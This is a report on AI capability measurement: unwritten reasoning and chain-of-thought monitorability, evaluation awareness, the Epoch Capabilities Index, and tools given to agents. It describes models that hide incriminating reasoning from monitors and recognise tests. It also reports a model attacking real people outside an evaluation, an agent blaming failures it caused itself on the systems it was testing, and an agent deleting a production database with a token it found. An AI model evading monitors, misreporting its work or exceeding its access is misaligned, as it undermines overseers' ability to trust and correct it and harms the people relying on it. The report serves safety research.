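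Astra did better still when the team added the numbers from 1 to 500 to the end of each competition problem, which raised its accuracy by about 12 points. The numbers contain no hints, but they give the model more tokens over which to calculate. Some of the benefit of a chain of thought may therefore come from the extra computation rather than from the meaning of the words.

### A horizon with a soft upper end

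The team estimates that Astra's 50% horizon without written reasoning is between 8 minutes and 1 hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the team had forecast that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Even the low end of Astra's range is above the 2028 forecast.

The range is wide because Astra has nearly exhausted the suite. It scored at least 98% on 10 benchmarks, compared with four for GPT-5.5. When a model gets almost everything right on a benchmark, we know that its limit lies beyond the hardest question, but not how far beyond. But Astra still fails most of the sudoku and KenKen puzzles, many of which take people only minutes. Its success depends more on the kind of task than on how long the task takes people, so a curve based on length fits its results badly.

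The curve fitted to the 31 short-answer benchmarks as they stand gives a 50% horizon of 2.5 hours and an 80% horizon of one minute. These are 7.2 doublings apart, and the log-odds of success fall by 1.39 between 80% and 50%, so each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds by only about 0.19. The equivalent slope for GPT-5 on METR's tasks was 0.56. Because Astra's slope is so shallow, small errors change its horizon a lot. If its log-odds were 0.5 higher at every length, enough to raise a 50% chance of success to 62%, its horizon would grow sixfold. The same change would not quite double GPT-5's horizon on METR's tasks.

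To get a usable estimate, the team added ten imaginary benchmarks, with problems that would take people 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail every question. This lowered the estimated horizon from 2.5 hours to about 19 minutes, with a 95% interval from 8 minutes to 1 hour. The result depends on the number of imaginary benchmarks. With only three, whose problems would take people 4, 8 and 16 hours, the central estimate is 43 minutes and the interval extends to five hours.

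A commenter on the post asked what evidence supported the assumption of total failure. The team replied that Astra already does poorly on some short puzzles, so it would surely fail harder versions, and that a horizon of, say, 32 hours is implausible. This argument is reasonable for the longest tasks but less so for those of two to four hours, some of which Astra might well solve. The lower limit is better supported. When the team instead dropped the benchmarks on which Astra's results barely varied, the estimated horizon was 9 minutes, which is probably too low because it ignores what Astra does best. The horizon is therefore probably above 8 minutes, but there is no reliable upper limit.

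The size of the jump from GPT-5.5 is also uncertain when expressed in minutes. The team had estimated GPT-5.5's horizon at 3 minutes, with an interval from less than a minute to just over an hour, which covers Astra's entire range. The scores on individual benchmarks are better evidence of a change.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested Astra separately before release and estimated its horizon at about 30 minutes on mathematics alone. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026) notes that the Institute had little time for the test and warned that contamination may have inflated the figure. A test is contaminated when the model has seen its problems, or close copies, during training. Contamination especially matters here because recalling an answer takes no reasoning. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), the Institute's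 figure was about 40 minutes by December, measured by how long strong competition students would need. The same report gives at most six minutes for any model the Institute had tested earlier.

Think Fast estimates 24 minutes, with an interval from 17 to 41, on its own competition mathematics benchmark, so the two groups roughly agree on mathematics. The figure could be different for other kinds of reasoning.

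### Better prediction, less writing

A model first learns to predict text, in a stage called pretraining, before developers train it to follow instructions and reason. They measure how well it predicts by its *perplexity*:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

Here N is the number of tokens in a sample of text, and p is the probability the model assigned to each token that actually came next. Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

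The OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining reason better without a chain of thought. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the link and asks all the leading developers to publish their own figures. One plausible explanation is that human writing often gives a conclusion without the working, so a model has to do some of the working internally to predict the conclusion.

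If that is right, developers cannot easily remove the ability, because it comes from the same progress that makes models better at nearly everything. They have some choice over architecture, though, and Wang and colleagues found that certain design changes also improve unwritten reasoning. Wang and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what its chain of thought contains. They call unwritten reasoning and this control imperfect proxies for how well overseers can monitor a model, but they expect chain-of-thought monitoring to get harder as models become more intelligent.

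In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (2026) presented this limitation as reassuring. Six months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra controlled its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to include incriminating information in it.

The trend extends beyond OpenAI. In December AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening, and its technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), adds that some were weakening faster than AISI had anticipated. Google DeepMind also acknowledged that its Gemini 4 Argon was less monitorable than earlier versions, as 凤凰网 notes. Visible reasoning is becoming a less complete record of what a model has worked out. But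 AISI's findings on control come from tests in which it told models what to leave out of their reasoning, so they don't show how often models leave things out in ordinary use.

### When a model suspects a test

Chains of thought also reveal whether a model suspects it is being tested. In 96% of cases in one of the Institute's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

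This limits what good behaviour in a test can show. Suppose testers run such an evaluation 1,000 times and see no misbehaviour. Ordinary statistics would put the true rate below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence, but only for a model that nearly always suspects a test. Only about 40 of the runs would contain no such suspicion, and 40 clean runs are compatible with a misbehaviour rate of up to about 7%. Even in those 40, a model that can reason without writing might have recognised the test without mentioning it.

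A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it or acting differently. Anthropic looked for an effect on choices by examining the model's internal state as well as its text. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this examination linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the models' behaviour, or in which direction. If a model behaved the same whether or not it suspected a test, as Anthropic asks of Claude in its published principles, the suspicion would not make the results less reliable.

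Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the scope of an AISI evaluation in July 2026. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then simulated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

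### How much depends on the written record

A model that can reason without written steps is faster and cheaper to use. If a model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning before a 20-token answer, 99% of its output is reasoning. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to improve this skill, even if they would prefer to keep reasoning readable. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has warned against a race into unmonitorability.

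Astra's horizon is about 40 hours with tools and written reasoning, which is 60 to 160 times the 15 to 40 minutes that Think Fast gives as the most likely range without written reasoning. The two figures come from different tasks, so the ratio is rough, but it suggests that a long and difficult plan would still leave a written trace. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could conceal complex reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and thinks the risk may largely be confined to tasks that need little reasoning. The Institute considers monitoring still useful, especially for behaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

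However, some harmful decisions need very little reasoning. A person can decide in a few seconds to conceal a failed test. A long task also gives an agent many chances to reason briefly without writing, and it is unclear whether those short steps could add up to a long plan. Think Fast does not test this, because it poses each question separately.

Overseers have other evidence, including an agent's actions and the calculations inside the model. Two of the Think Fast benchmarks suggest how much they would lose by relying on actions alone. In both, Astra was the monitor and had to judge immediately whether another agent was committing sabotage. At a false-alarm rate of 1.5%, it caught 54% of the sabotage when it saw only the agent's actions and 99% when it also saw the agent's reasoning.

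Developers may also be able to make a model's written reasoning more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a training method that rewards a model for how much its chain of thought reveals about its eventual output. Bakker and Anwar tried it on three models whose chains of thought had become less monitorable, each for a different reason, and monitoring improved in all three. The method does not remove a model's ability to reason without writing.

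In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside OpenAI, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI takes this as a sign of better alignment, which its other tests also support. But if the monitor that raised the flags relied partly on the chain of thought, some of the drop could have come from Astra writing down less of its reasoning.

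## Breadth in one number: the Epoch Capabilities Index and real work

GPT-6 Astra's scores without written reasoning ranged from 100% on questions about cause and effect to 15% on KenKen puzzles. Breadth is hard to score because a single capability figure has to average over differences like this, and the average depends on which tests go into it.

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring method, and it is informative only over a limited range of ability. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes a trade-off in choosing the problems. If they are all about equally hard, the benchmark separates models near that level well but hardly distinguishes any others. If they range from easy to very hard, it covers more models, but only a few problems are at the right difficulty for each one, so the scores are noisy. Each benchmark also favours certain skills. SWE-Bench Pro, which tests programming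 agents, reveals much more about coding than about mathematics.

A benchmark also becomes saturated once the best models get almost everything right, and further progress then barely changes the scores. Researchers write a harder one, but may never test older models on it. The typical model therefore has scores on only a minority of benchmarks, and a plain average of those scores would favor models tested on the easier ones.

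Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to work around these gaps. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes it as a single scale of general capability that combines 41 benchmarks. A model scores higher if it does better on harder benchmarks.

### Joining the benchmarks

The index uses *item response theory*, a method from educational testing that lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI likens it to chess ratings. A player has a rating, a chess puzzle can have one too, and the difference between them predicts whether the player will solve the puzzle. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

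$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

C is the capability of model m (its ECI score), and D is the difficulty of benchmark b on the same scale. When C and D are equal, the model's expected score on the benchmark is 50%. The slope α determines how quickly benchmark scores rise as models improve.

Take two models with index scores of 140 and 150, and two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract grid patterns, has a slope of 0.21. For the weaker model, C − D is −5.4. On WeirdML, multiplying by the slope gives −0.43, which the formula turns into an expected score of 39%. The other three work the same way:

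| Model | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Index score 140 | 39% | 24% |
| Index score 150 | 59% | 72% |

The same ten index points are worth 20 percentage points on one benchmark and 48 on the other.

Epoch has to work in the opposite direction, from benchmark scores to capability. Suppose one model was tested only on WeirdML and another only on ARC-AGI, and both scored 60%. The log-odds of 60% are 0.41. Dividing 0.41 by each benchmark's slope puts the first model 5.1 points above its benchmark's difficulty, at 150.5, and the second 1.9 points above, at 147.3. The first model gets the higher estimate because getting from 50% to 60% takes more ability on WeirdML than on ARC-AGI.

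This calculation takes the difficulties and slopes as known, but Epoch has to estimate those too, using models tested on more than one benchmark. If a dozen models all score lower on one benchmark than on another, the first is probably harder. If their scores are more spread out on the first, its slope is probably steeper. A chain of such overlaps can link an old benchmark to a new one even if no model has been tested on both.

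Epoch estimates the models' capabilities and the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes together, allowing some benchmarks to be noisier than others. The fit gives a range of plausible values for each model, and Epoch reports their average with a 90% interval. A model qualifies only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, since scores near 0% or 100% give little information about its ability. Epoch doesn't use release dates or computing power in the fit, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

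By convention, Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and scores other models relative to those two. The scale has no maximum, and its zero point is arbitrary.

### The leaders and the pace of progress

In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index at 169, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol at 168 and Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 at 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.2 then set a record of 174. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026, *The Epoch Brief*, November) describe that score as above the trend for reasoning models before Astra. On a benchmark where a model at 169 would score 50%, a model at 174 would score 60% if the benchmark had WeirdML's slope and 74% if it had ARC-AGI's.

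Gaps of a point or two on the index mean little. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 and Fable 5.1 164, while the October newsletter gives them 169 and 166. Epoch refits the index as new results come in, so a model's score can change even if the model stays the same.

Lee also breaks the index down by subject. Astra's 170 in mathematics was a record, but its 164 in software engineering was behind Fable 5.1's 167. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has a similar weakness on GDPx, a separate test of 206 tasks in 11 fields, including cybersecurity, biology and chip design. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, rank it first overall but call it bad at software engineering. They left out industries such as government and real estate because they wanted the fields where frontier models matter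 most. Choosing fields by their share of the economy might produce a different ranking of the same models.

Fable 5.2 is 24 points above GPT-5, which came out 15 months earlier. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart by definition and were released about 14 months apart. On this scale, progress looks fairly steady, perhaps slightly faster than before. It looks very different on METR's chart, where the time horizon rises from about two hours for GPT-5 to about 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra.

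### What a point is worth

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that the two charts are essentially the same picture with a different vertical axis, and that neither axis measures capability. The logarithm of a model's time horizon tracks its index score fairly closely, so a straight line on the index chart becomes an exponential curve on the time-horizon chart. We would need an *interval scale* to say which shape is right. On such a scale, one unit always represents the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius represents the same amount of warming. Lewis thinks no measure of AI capability has this property.

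If one pupil answers six out of ten questions correctly on a mathematics test and another answers four, the first is probably better at the subject. But we can't conclude that the first is 50% better, because the size of the gap depends on which questions the teacher chose.

Item response theory estimates the difficulty of each test, which appears to solve this, but Lewis replies that the distances between models then come from the formula. Epoch uses the logistic curve by convention, and other curves can fit benchmark data just as well. Epoch also assumes that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, differing only in position and slope. Without that assumption, the data determine little more than the order of the models. Epoch also has far less data than the designers of human ability tests, who may try hundreds of questions on thousands of people. Lewis counts about 50 benchmarks and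 200 models.

Even if we accept the formula, the same gap on the index means different improvements on different benchmarks. The 24 points between GPT-5 and Fable 5.2 multiply the odds corresponding to the expected score by about 7 on a benchmark with WeirdML's slope and by about 150 on one with ARC-AGI's. Fable 5.2 also isn't 16% more capable just because its score of 174 is 16% higher than GPT-5's 150, since Epoch could have put the zero anywhere. GPT-5's score was 2.7 before Epoch changed the scale.

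Time horizons do have a true zero, so two hours is twice one hour, but capability may not be proportional to the horizon. Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 has one of 719. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that single version update would have been a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. Lewis finds this implausible and suggests that the exponential growth in horizons has more to do with how steeply people's working time rises as tasks get harder for them.

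How much these problems matter depends on how the index is used. It can still rank models, and Lewis accepts that the broad order is informative. Index scores and ranks have a correlation of about 0.97, so replacing every score with the model's rank changes very little.

Stretching part of the scale would also not change estimates of how far one group of models trails another in time, because these need only the order of the models and their release dates. Epoch has a version of the index for cybersecurity, the Cyber ECI. The best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), GLM-5.3, scores 160 on it, between GPT-5.4, from March 2026, and GPT-5.5, from April. From this comparison, Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry of Epoch estimate that open-weight models are six to seven months behind, as Mantell and Stewart report.

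Claims about acceleration are the most vulnerable. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper that introduced the method, proposes using it to detect the rapid speed-up that some researchers expect if AI automates AI research. Both the index and METR's time horizon appear to rise faster from about mid-2024. But Lewis points out that researchers introduced many new benchmarks around then, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the areas where the new reasoning models did best. Benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as those of earlier benchmarks. WeirdML, a single benchmark with a shallow slope, does not show the acceleration.

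Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive. Better models and tests that suit them arrived together, so their effects are hard to separate. Running the same benchmarks on models from before and after a suspected speed-up would help. A smooth distortion of the scale cannot by itself produce a sudden break at one date, so a break on those benchmarks would be much better evidence of a speed-up, although "twice as capable" would still have no clear meaning.

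### Eleven tasks at Epoch

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch tested these two models and four others on real tasks from its work in November. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the two highest scores on its index.

In October, Epoch tested six slightly older models on 11 tasks of this kind in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

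Epoch graded the results against a rubric, a list of the points on which it would judge an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand the task over. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leaders, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. If an employee had submitted any of these outputs, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for revision.

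The models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could run. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures, which its own setup had caused, as an important finding about the models. When Fable 5.1 was asked for a graphic and given many examples of Epoch's style, it crammed so much into the chart that it was hard to read.

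Hong and colleagues warn that 65% does not mean the models are 65% of the way to doing the job, because they may have met the easier items on the rubric. Lewis's point applies to this score too. The sample is also small and comes from a single research organisation. But the test includes much that ordinary benchmarks leave out, such as finding the relevant background and deciding what matters, and no developer could have trained a model on publicly available answers.

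Ethan Mollick, who writes about the use of AI at work, is more impressed. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judges that Fable 5.2 almost qualifies, though it still falls well behind people in parts of many tasks. These views can both be right, because a model can match an expert on most parts of a job and still do the rest badly enough that an employer would send the work back.

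### From capability to effects

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and call AI transformative, but they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability.

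Epoch's results and METR's results on tasks that call for judgment both support the first claim, at least on the existence of a gap. It is harder to establish whether the gap is growing, because comparing its size now with its size a year ago requires the equal intervals that Lewis says we lack. It might be better to measure the gap in months, by recording how long models take to master the open-ended version of a task after they master the checkable version.

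Epoch's experience with charts fits the second claim. It dropped one basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. For the other tasks, an employee still has to find and fix the mistakes. A rise from 65% to 90% might therefore save less labour than the last few points after that, which would let the employee stop checking.

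The slow pace of organisations is less reassuring when it comes to harm, because a criminal can start using a new model without retraining staff or rewriting procedures, while defenders usually have to do both. In a controlled test, Epoch had GLM-5.3 study security patches for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users. The model worked out from the patches how to attack unprotected copies and built working exploits for six versions, at about $1,000 each. The faster attackers can do this, the more it matters how quickly fixes reach users. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks, and slow patching is a good argument for that view.

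### What a general score reveals about danger

Lewis notes that AI models which do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, much as people's results on different mental tests are correlated. A general score should therefore give some indication of skill at dangerous tasks too, though there is little direct evidence of this. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tie at 169 on the general index and at 171 on the Cyber ECI. These ties are consistent with a close relationship between the two indexes, but two models are too few to establish one, and Mantell and Stewart caution that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

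A model with a low general score may still be dangerous. Epoch AI acknowledges that the index can give highly specialised models low scores, much as Legg and Hutter's formula does with Deep Blue. A model can also be dangerous when others are ahead of it. GLM-5.3 built its Firefox exploits despite being 11 points behind the leaders on the Cyber ECI. The danger depends on whether a model is good enough for a particular attack, and no point on the scale marks that level.

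Breadth makes the most difference when a harmful project has many different parts. Someone extorting a company has to find a weakness, write code, work out which stolen files matter, estimate what the victim can pay and write a convincing demand. Separate narrow systems might manage each part, but a person would have to carry results from one to the next and know enough about every part to choose what to pass on. A broad model can keep the whole project in one record. Something it reads in a contract while sorting the files can affect the demand it writes later, without a person having to point out the connection.

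When a project needs every step to succeed, a model with uneven skills can be much less capable of completing it than its average suggests. Suppose such a project has five steps, and two models each average an 80% success rate across them. The first has an independent 80% chance of success at each step, so it completes the project about 33% of the time. The second always succeeds at four steps and always fails at the fifth, so it never completes the project alone.

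If a person can do the fifth step, the second model now succeeds every time, while the first model's chance rises only to 41%. Uneven ability therefore protects better against a misaligned agent working alone than against misuse. At present, the weak steps are often those that need open-ended judgment, which a person directing the model may be able to supply. An agent working alone would have to get that help from someone else or from another model with different weaknesses.

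## The tools agents are given: a survey of 177,000

Time horizons and index scores don't measure what an operator connects a model to, which also affects how dangerous it is. In a March 2026 study for the UK AI Security Institute, Stein examined this without testing any models. Stein counted the tools that developers had published for agents, sorted them by what they let an agent do, and tracked how often people downloaded them. These data roughly measure what people enable agents in general to do.

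### The Model Context Protocol

Most public agent tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic released in November 2024 and that OpenAI and Google also support. Anyone can write one small program, called an MCP server, that lets every agent supporting MCP use a particular service. Without a shared standard, each agent's developer would have to write separate code for every service the agent uses.

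An MCP server gives the agent's scaffold a list of the server's tools, with a description of each tool and the inputs it needs. When the model writes a request to use one, the scaffold forwards the request to the server, which carries it out and returns the result. One server for the cryptocurrency network Base has a tool that checks a wallet's balance and another that sends money from it. The user supplies the wallet's private key in advance, so the agent can make payments without further approval.

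### Finding and sorting the tools

Stein searched GitHub, where programmers share code, and Smithery, a directory of MCP servers, and found 73,338 candidate servers. Many were duplicates, had attracted no interest or did not clearly describe any tools. Removing these left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, which developers created between November 2024 and February 2026.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model, then sorted the tools by their direct impact. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent. Sonnet also matched each tool to one of 18,796 work tasks in O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database of occupations, by choosing a broad field first and then narrowing down. People with graduate degrees in machine learning classified samples without seeing Sonnet's answers. They agreed with Sonnet 81% of the time on direct impact and 78%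 on the field of work, but only 72% on whether a server gave access to a narrow environment or an open one.

Stein estimated use from monthly download counts on npm and PyPI, two registries from which programmers install software. Only 3,854 of the servers had download figures, so the findings about use are based on about a fifth of the collection.

### Five attributes that widen an agent's reach

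Stein argues that five attributes of tools expand an agent's action space and so amplify risk:

| Attribute | Less reach | More reach | What Stein found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting instead of reading | Search for tickets on Ticketmaster | Send cryptocurrency through Coinbase | Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads |
| Open instead of narrow environment | Send cryptocurrency through Coinbase | Operate a whole computer with Desktop Commander | General-purpose tools rose from 41% to 50% of downloads |
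| Higher stakes | Test software with Spira | Make financial trades with MetaTrader | Most action tools support medium-stakes occupations |
| Wider use | MetaTrader, used mainly in Cyprus | Google Workspace tools, used worldwide | Software work made up 67% of tools and 90% of server downloads |
| Written by AI | A server that people wrote alone | A server whose change history credits Claude Code | AI-assisted servers rose from 6% to 62% of new ones |

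The figures for AI assistance run from January 2025 to February 2026, and the other trends start in November 2024.

The tools developers publish are quite different from the ones people install. Half of the published tools only read data, and 36% can act. General-purpose tools make up 14% of those published but 45% of downloads over the whole period. Counting published tools would therefore understate the share of installs that can change things.

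The first two attributes also tend to occur together. About 94% of downloads of general-purpose servers were of servers that let agents act, while 95% of downloaded perception tools worked only in narrow environments. Agents can therefore do the most in the environments that are hardest to control. An operator can easily block a tool that only sends cryptocurrency, or limit how much it sends. A browser is harder to restrict, because the same tool can read a page, download malware or fill in a form. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

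AI authorship matters indirectly, because when agents can write tools for other agents, the supply of tools no longer depends on how fast people can program, and people may not be able to review them all. The number of public tools grew 36-fold between January 2025 and February 2026, while monthly server downloads rose from about 80,000 to 14 million.

### Watching for payments

Stein applied the method to financial transactions in a trial with the UK's financial authorities, and the monitor is now part of a collaboration between the Institute and the Bank of England. One worry is that many agents running on the same few models could withdraw money at the same time and cause a bank run. Another is that agents will move money into cryptocurrency, where payments are harder to reverse and regulators have less oversight.

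Sonnet rated each server on how freely it let an agent pay. Among payment tools, those that only show invoices or account history got the lowest rating. Tools that create a payment link for a person to use rated higher, followed by those that pay through a company such as Stripe or PayPal. Tools that send funds directly, as the Base server does, got the highest rating. Stein found 47 public servers that could make payments in January 2025 and 1,578 by February 2026.

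That 34-fold increase is close to the growth in public tools of all kinds, which multiplied by 36 over the same months, so payment servers probably did not become a larger share of the total. The absolute number may matter more to a financial regulator, because the risk of a run depends on how much money agents can move.

The method's main advantage is early warning. A programmer published an unofficial server for Google Calendar in December 2024, four months before Anthropic added a calendar tool to its chatbot and eight months before OpenAI did. Stein suggests using tool counts to decide where to look, then asking companies for interviews and usage data.

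### How far to trust the counts

Downloads count how often people or automated processes install a server, whether or not an agent ever calls one of its tools. Setting up a coding agent on a new virtual machine can count as a download each time, while switching on a ready-made connector in Claude's own app usually does not count. Stein accepts that the figures may mostly reflect what developers are trying out.

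The rise in action tools also depends on how Stein converts server downloads into tool use. Each installation counts as one use of every tool on the server. Installing a browser server with 15 tools for clicking and typing and five for reading pages would add 15 uses of action tools and five of perception tools, even if the agent only reads. Thirteen servers account for 79% of npm downloads, so part of the shift from 27% to 65% could come from the popularity of a few servers that bundle many action tools. Among servers from registered companies, action tools rose even more, from 21% to 71% of downloads, but those servers account for more than half of all downloads in the study, so they are weaker confirmation of the overall trend than a separate sample would be.

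Stein's measure of stakes is the weakest of the five. O\*NET asks workers how much their decisions affect other people and their employer's money and reputation, and each tool gets the score of the occupation it supports. A tool that processes medical images therefore gets medicine's high score, although it can't prescribe anything. A tool that runs commands on a server gets only the medium score of systems administration, although one wrong command can destroy a company's records.

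The figures on AI authorship probably miss a lot of AI help. Stein looked for traces that coding agents leave in a project's history, but copying code from a chatbot leaves no such traces. In a sample of 197 projects, a commercial detector classified the documentation of 85 as AI-generated, and Stein's method had flagged only 24 of those. Some of the rise to 62% may come from programmers switching from chatbots to coding agents, which label their work automatically.

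The survey omits private tools, including those that companies build for their own systems, where the stakes may be highest. The counts will also become less informative as general-purpose tools spread, because we learn little about what an agent does from knowing that it has a browser. Stein expects the method to stop working if agents begin building their own tools as needed.

### What agents do with their tools

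Anthropic can see the actual tool calls made by its own models. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) analyses 998,481 calls that customers' agents made through the company's public programming interface. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of them, far more than any other field but well below the 90% in Stein's download data. This suggests that download counts overstate programming's share of agent use.

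About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions in this sample. The low share is compatible with Stein's finding that most downloaded tools can act, since many actions, such as editing a file, are easy to undo. Claude made these judgments from limited context and could not tell whether some of the actions were simulated or whether a person reviewed the results later.

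Anthropic also studied how much independence people give Claude Code. By default, the user must approve each action. New users turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people who had used the product about 750 times did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (the periods between Claude starting work and stopping), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks people stop checking every step and start watching for trouble instead.

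That works when trouble develops slowly enough for someone to step in. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% of turns went from less than 25 minutes to more than 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. People were also involved less often in harder work on the public interface, with some part in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex.

The length of the longest turns rose smoothly, even when new models came out. Anthropic concludes that models could already handle more independence than users give them. If so, users could give agents much more freedom without any improvement in the models. Anthropic also later found that the share of GitHub projects where coding agents were at work had more than doubled since late 2025.

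### Tendency and opportunity

Stein's central claim is that the model determines the tendency to misbehave and the tools determine whether harm follows. An accident in April 2026 illustrates the second part. Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, took nine seconds to delete the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses.

According to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”*, the agent found that two credentials did not match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. It used an access token it had found, and PocketOS had not realised that the token allowed this. The volume also held the recent backups. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), though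 PocketOS eventually got the data back. Some of the detail comes from the agent's own explanation afterwards, which may not be reliable.

The model contributed to the loss by guessing when it should have asked. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* points out that PocketOS had let the agent work on live systems instead of keeping it in a test environment. The same guess would have done little harm in a test environment or with a read-only token. Storing the backups elsewhere would have shortened the outage. None of these precautions requires a better model. Watching the agent would not have helped much, because nine seconds is too short for most people to notice a mistake and interrupt.

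The case also shows that tools alone are an incomplete measure of an agent's reach. The token let the agent delete, and the same tool with a weaker token would have been harmless. Nobody at PocketOS meant to give the agent that power, but they had left the token where the agent could find it.

Similar accidents have followed. In October an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of a season of a Swedish reality show (Landymore 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* lists 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. We can't use the list to estimate how common such damage is, because Cyera sells security products for AI and nobody knows how many agents ran without incident.

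The first half of Stein's claim is less secure. If each model had one general tendency to misbehave, different safety tests should rank models in much the same order. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) compared how four tests ranked 12 models. The tests covered harmful requests, prompt injection and breaking rules to reach a goal. Agreement between the rankings, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Four random rankings would average 0.25. Models that are about equally safe could change places by chance, so this does not prove that there is no general tendency. But a model that resists prompt injection may still break rules to meet a target, and an operator needs to know which weakness matters for the tools the agent has.

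The tools an agent is given also don't set a fixed limit on what it can do. An attacker can supply better ones, and a capable agent may obtain access that nobody gave it, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026.

### Reach into the physical world

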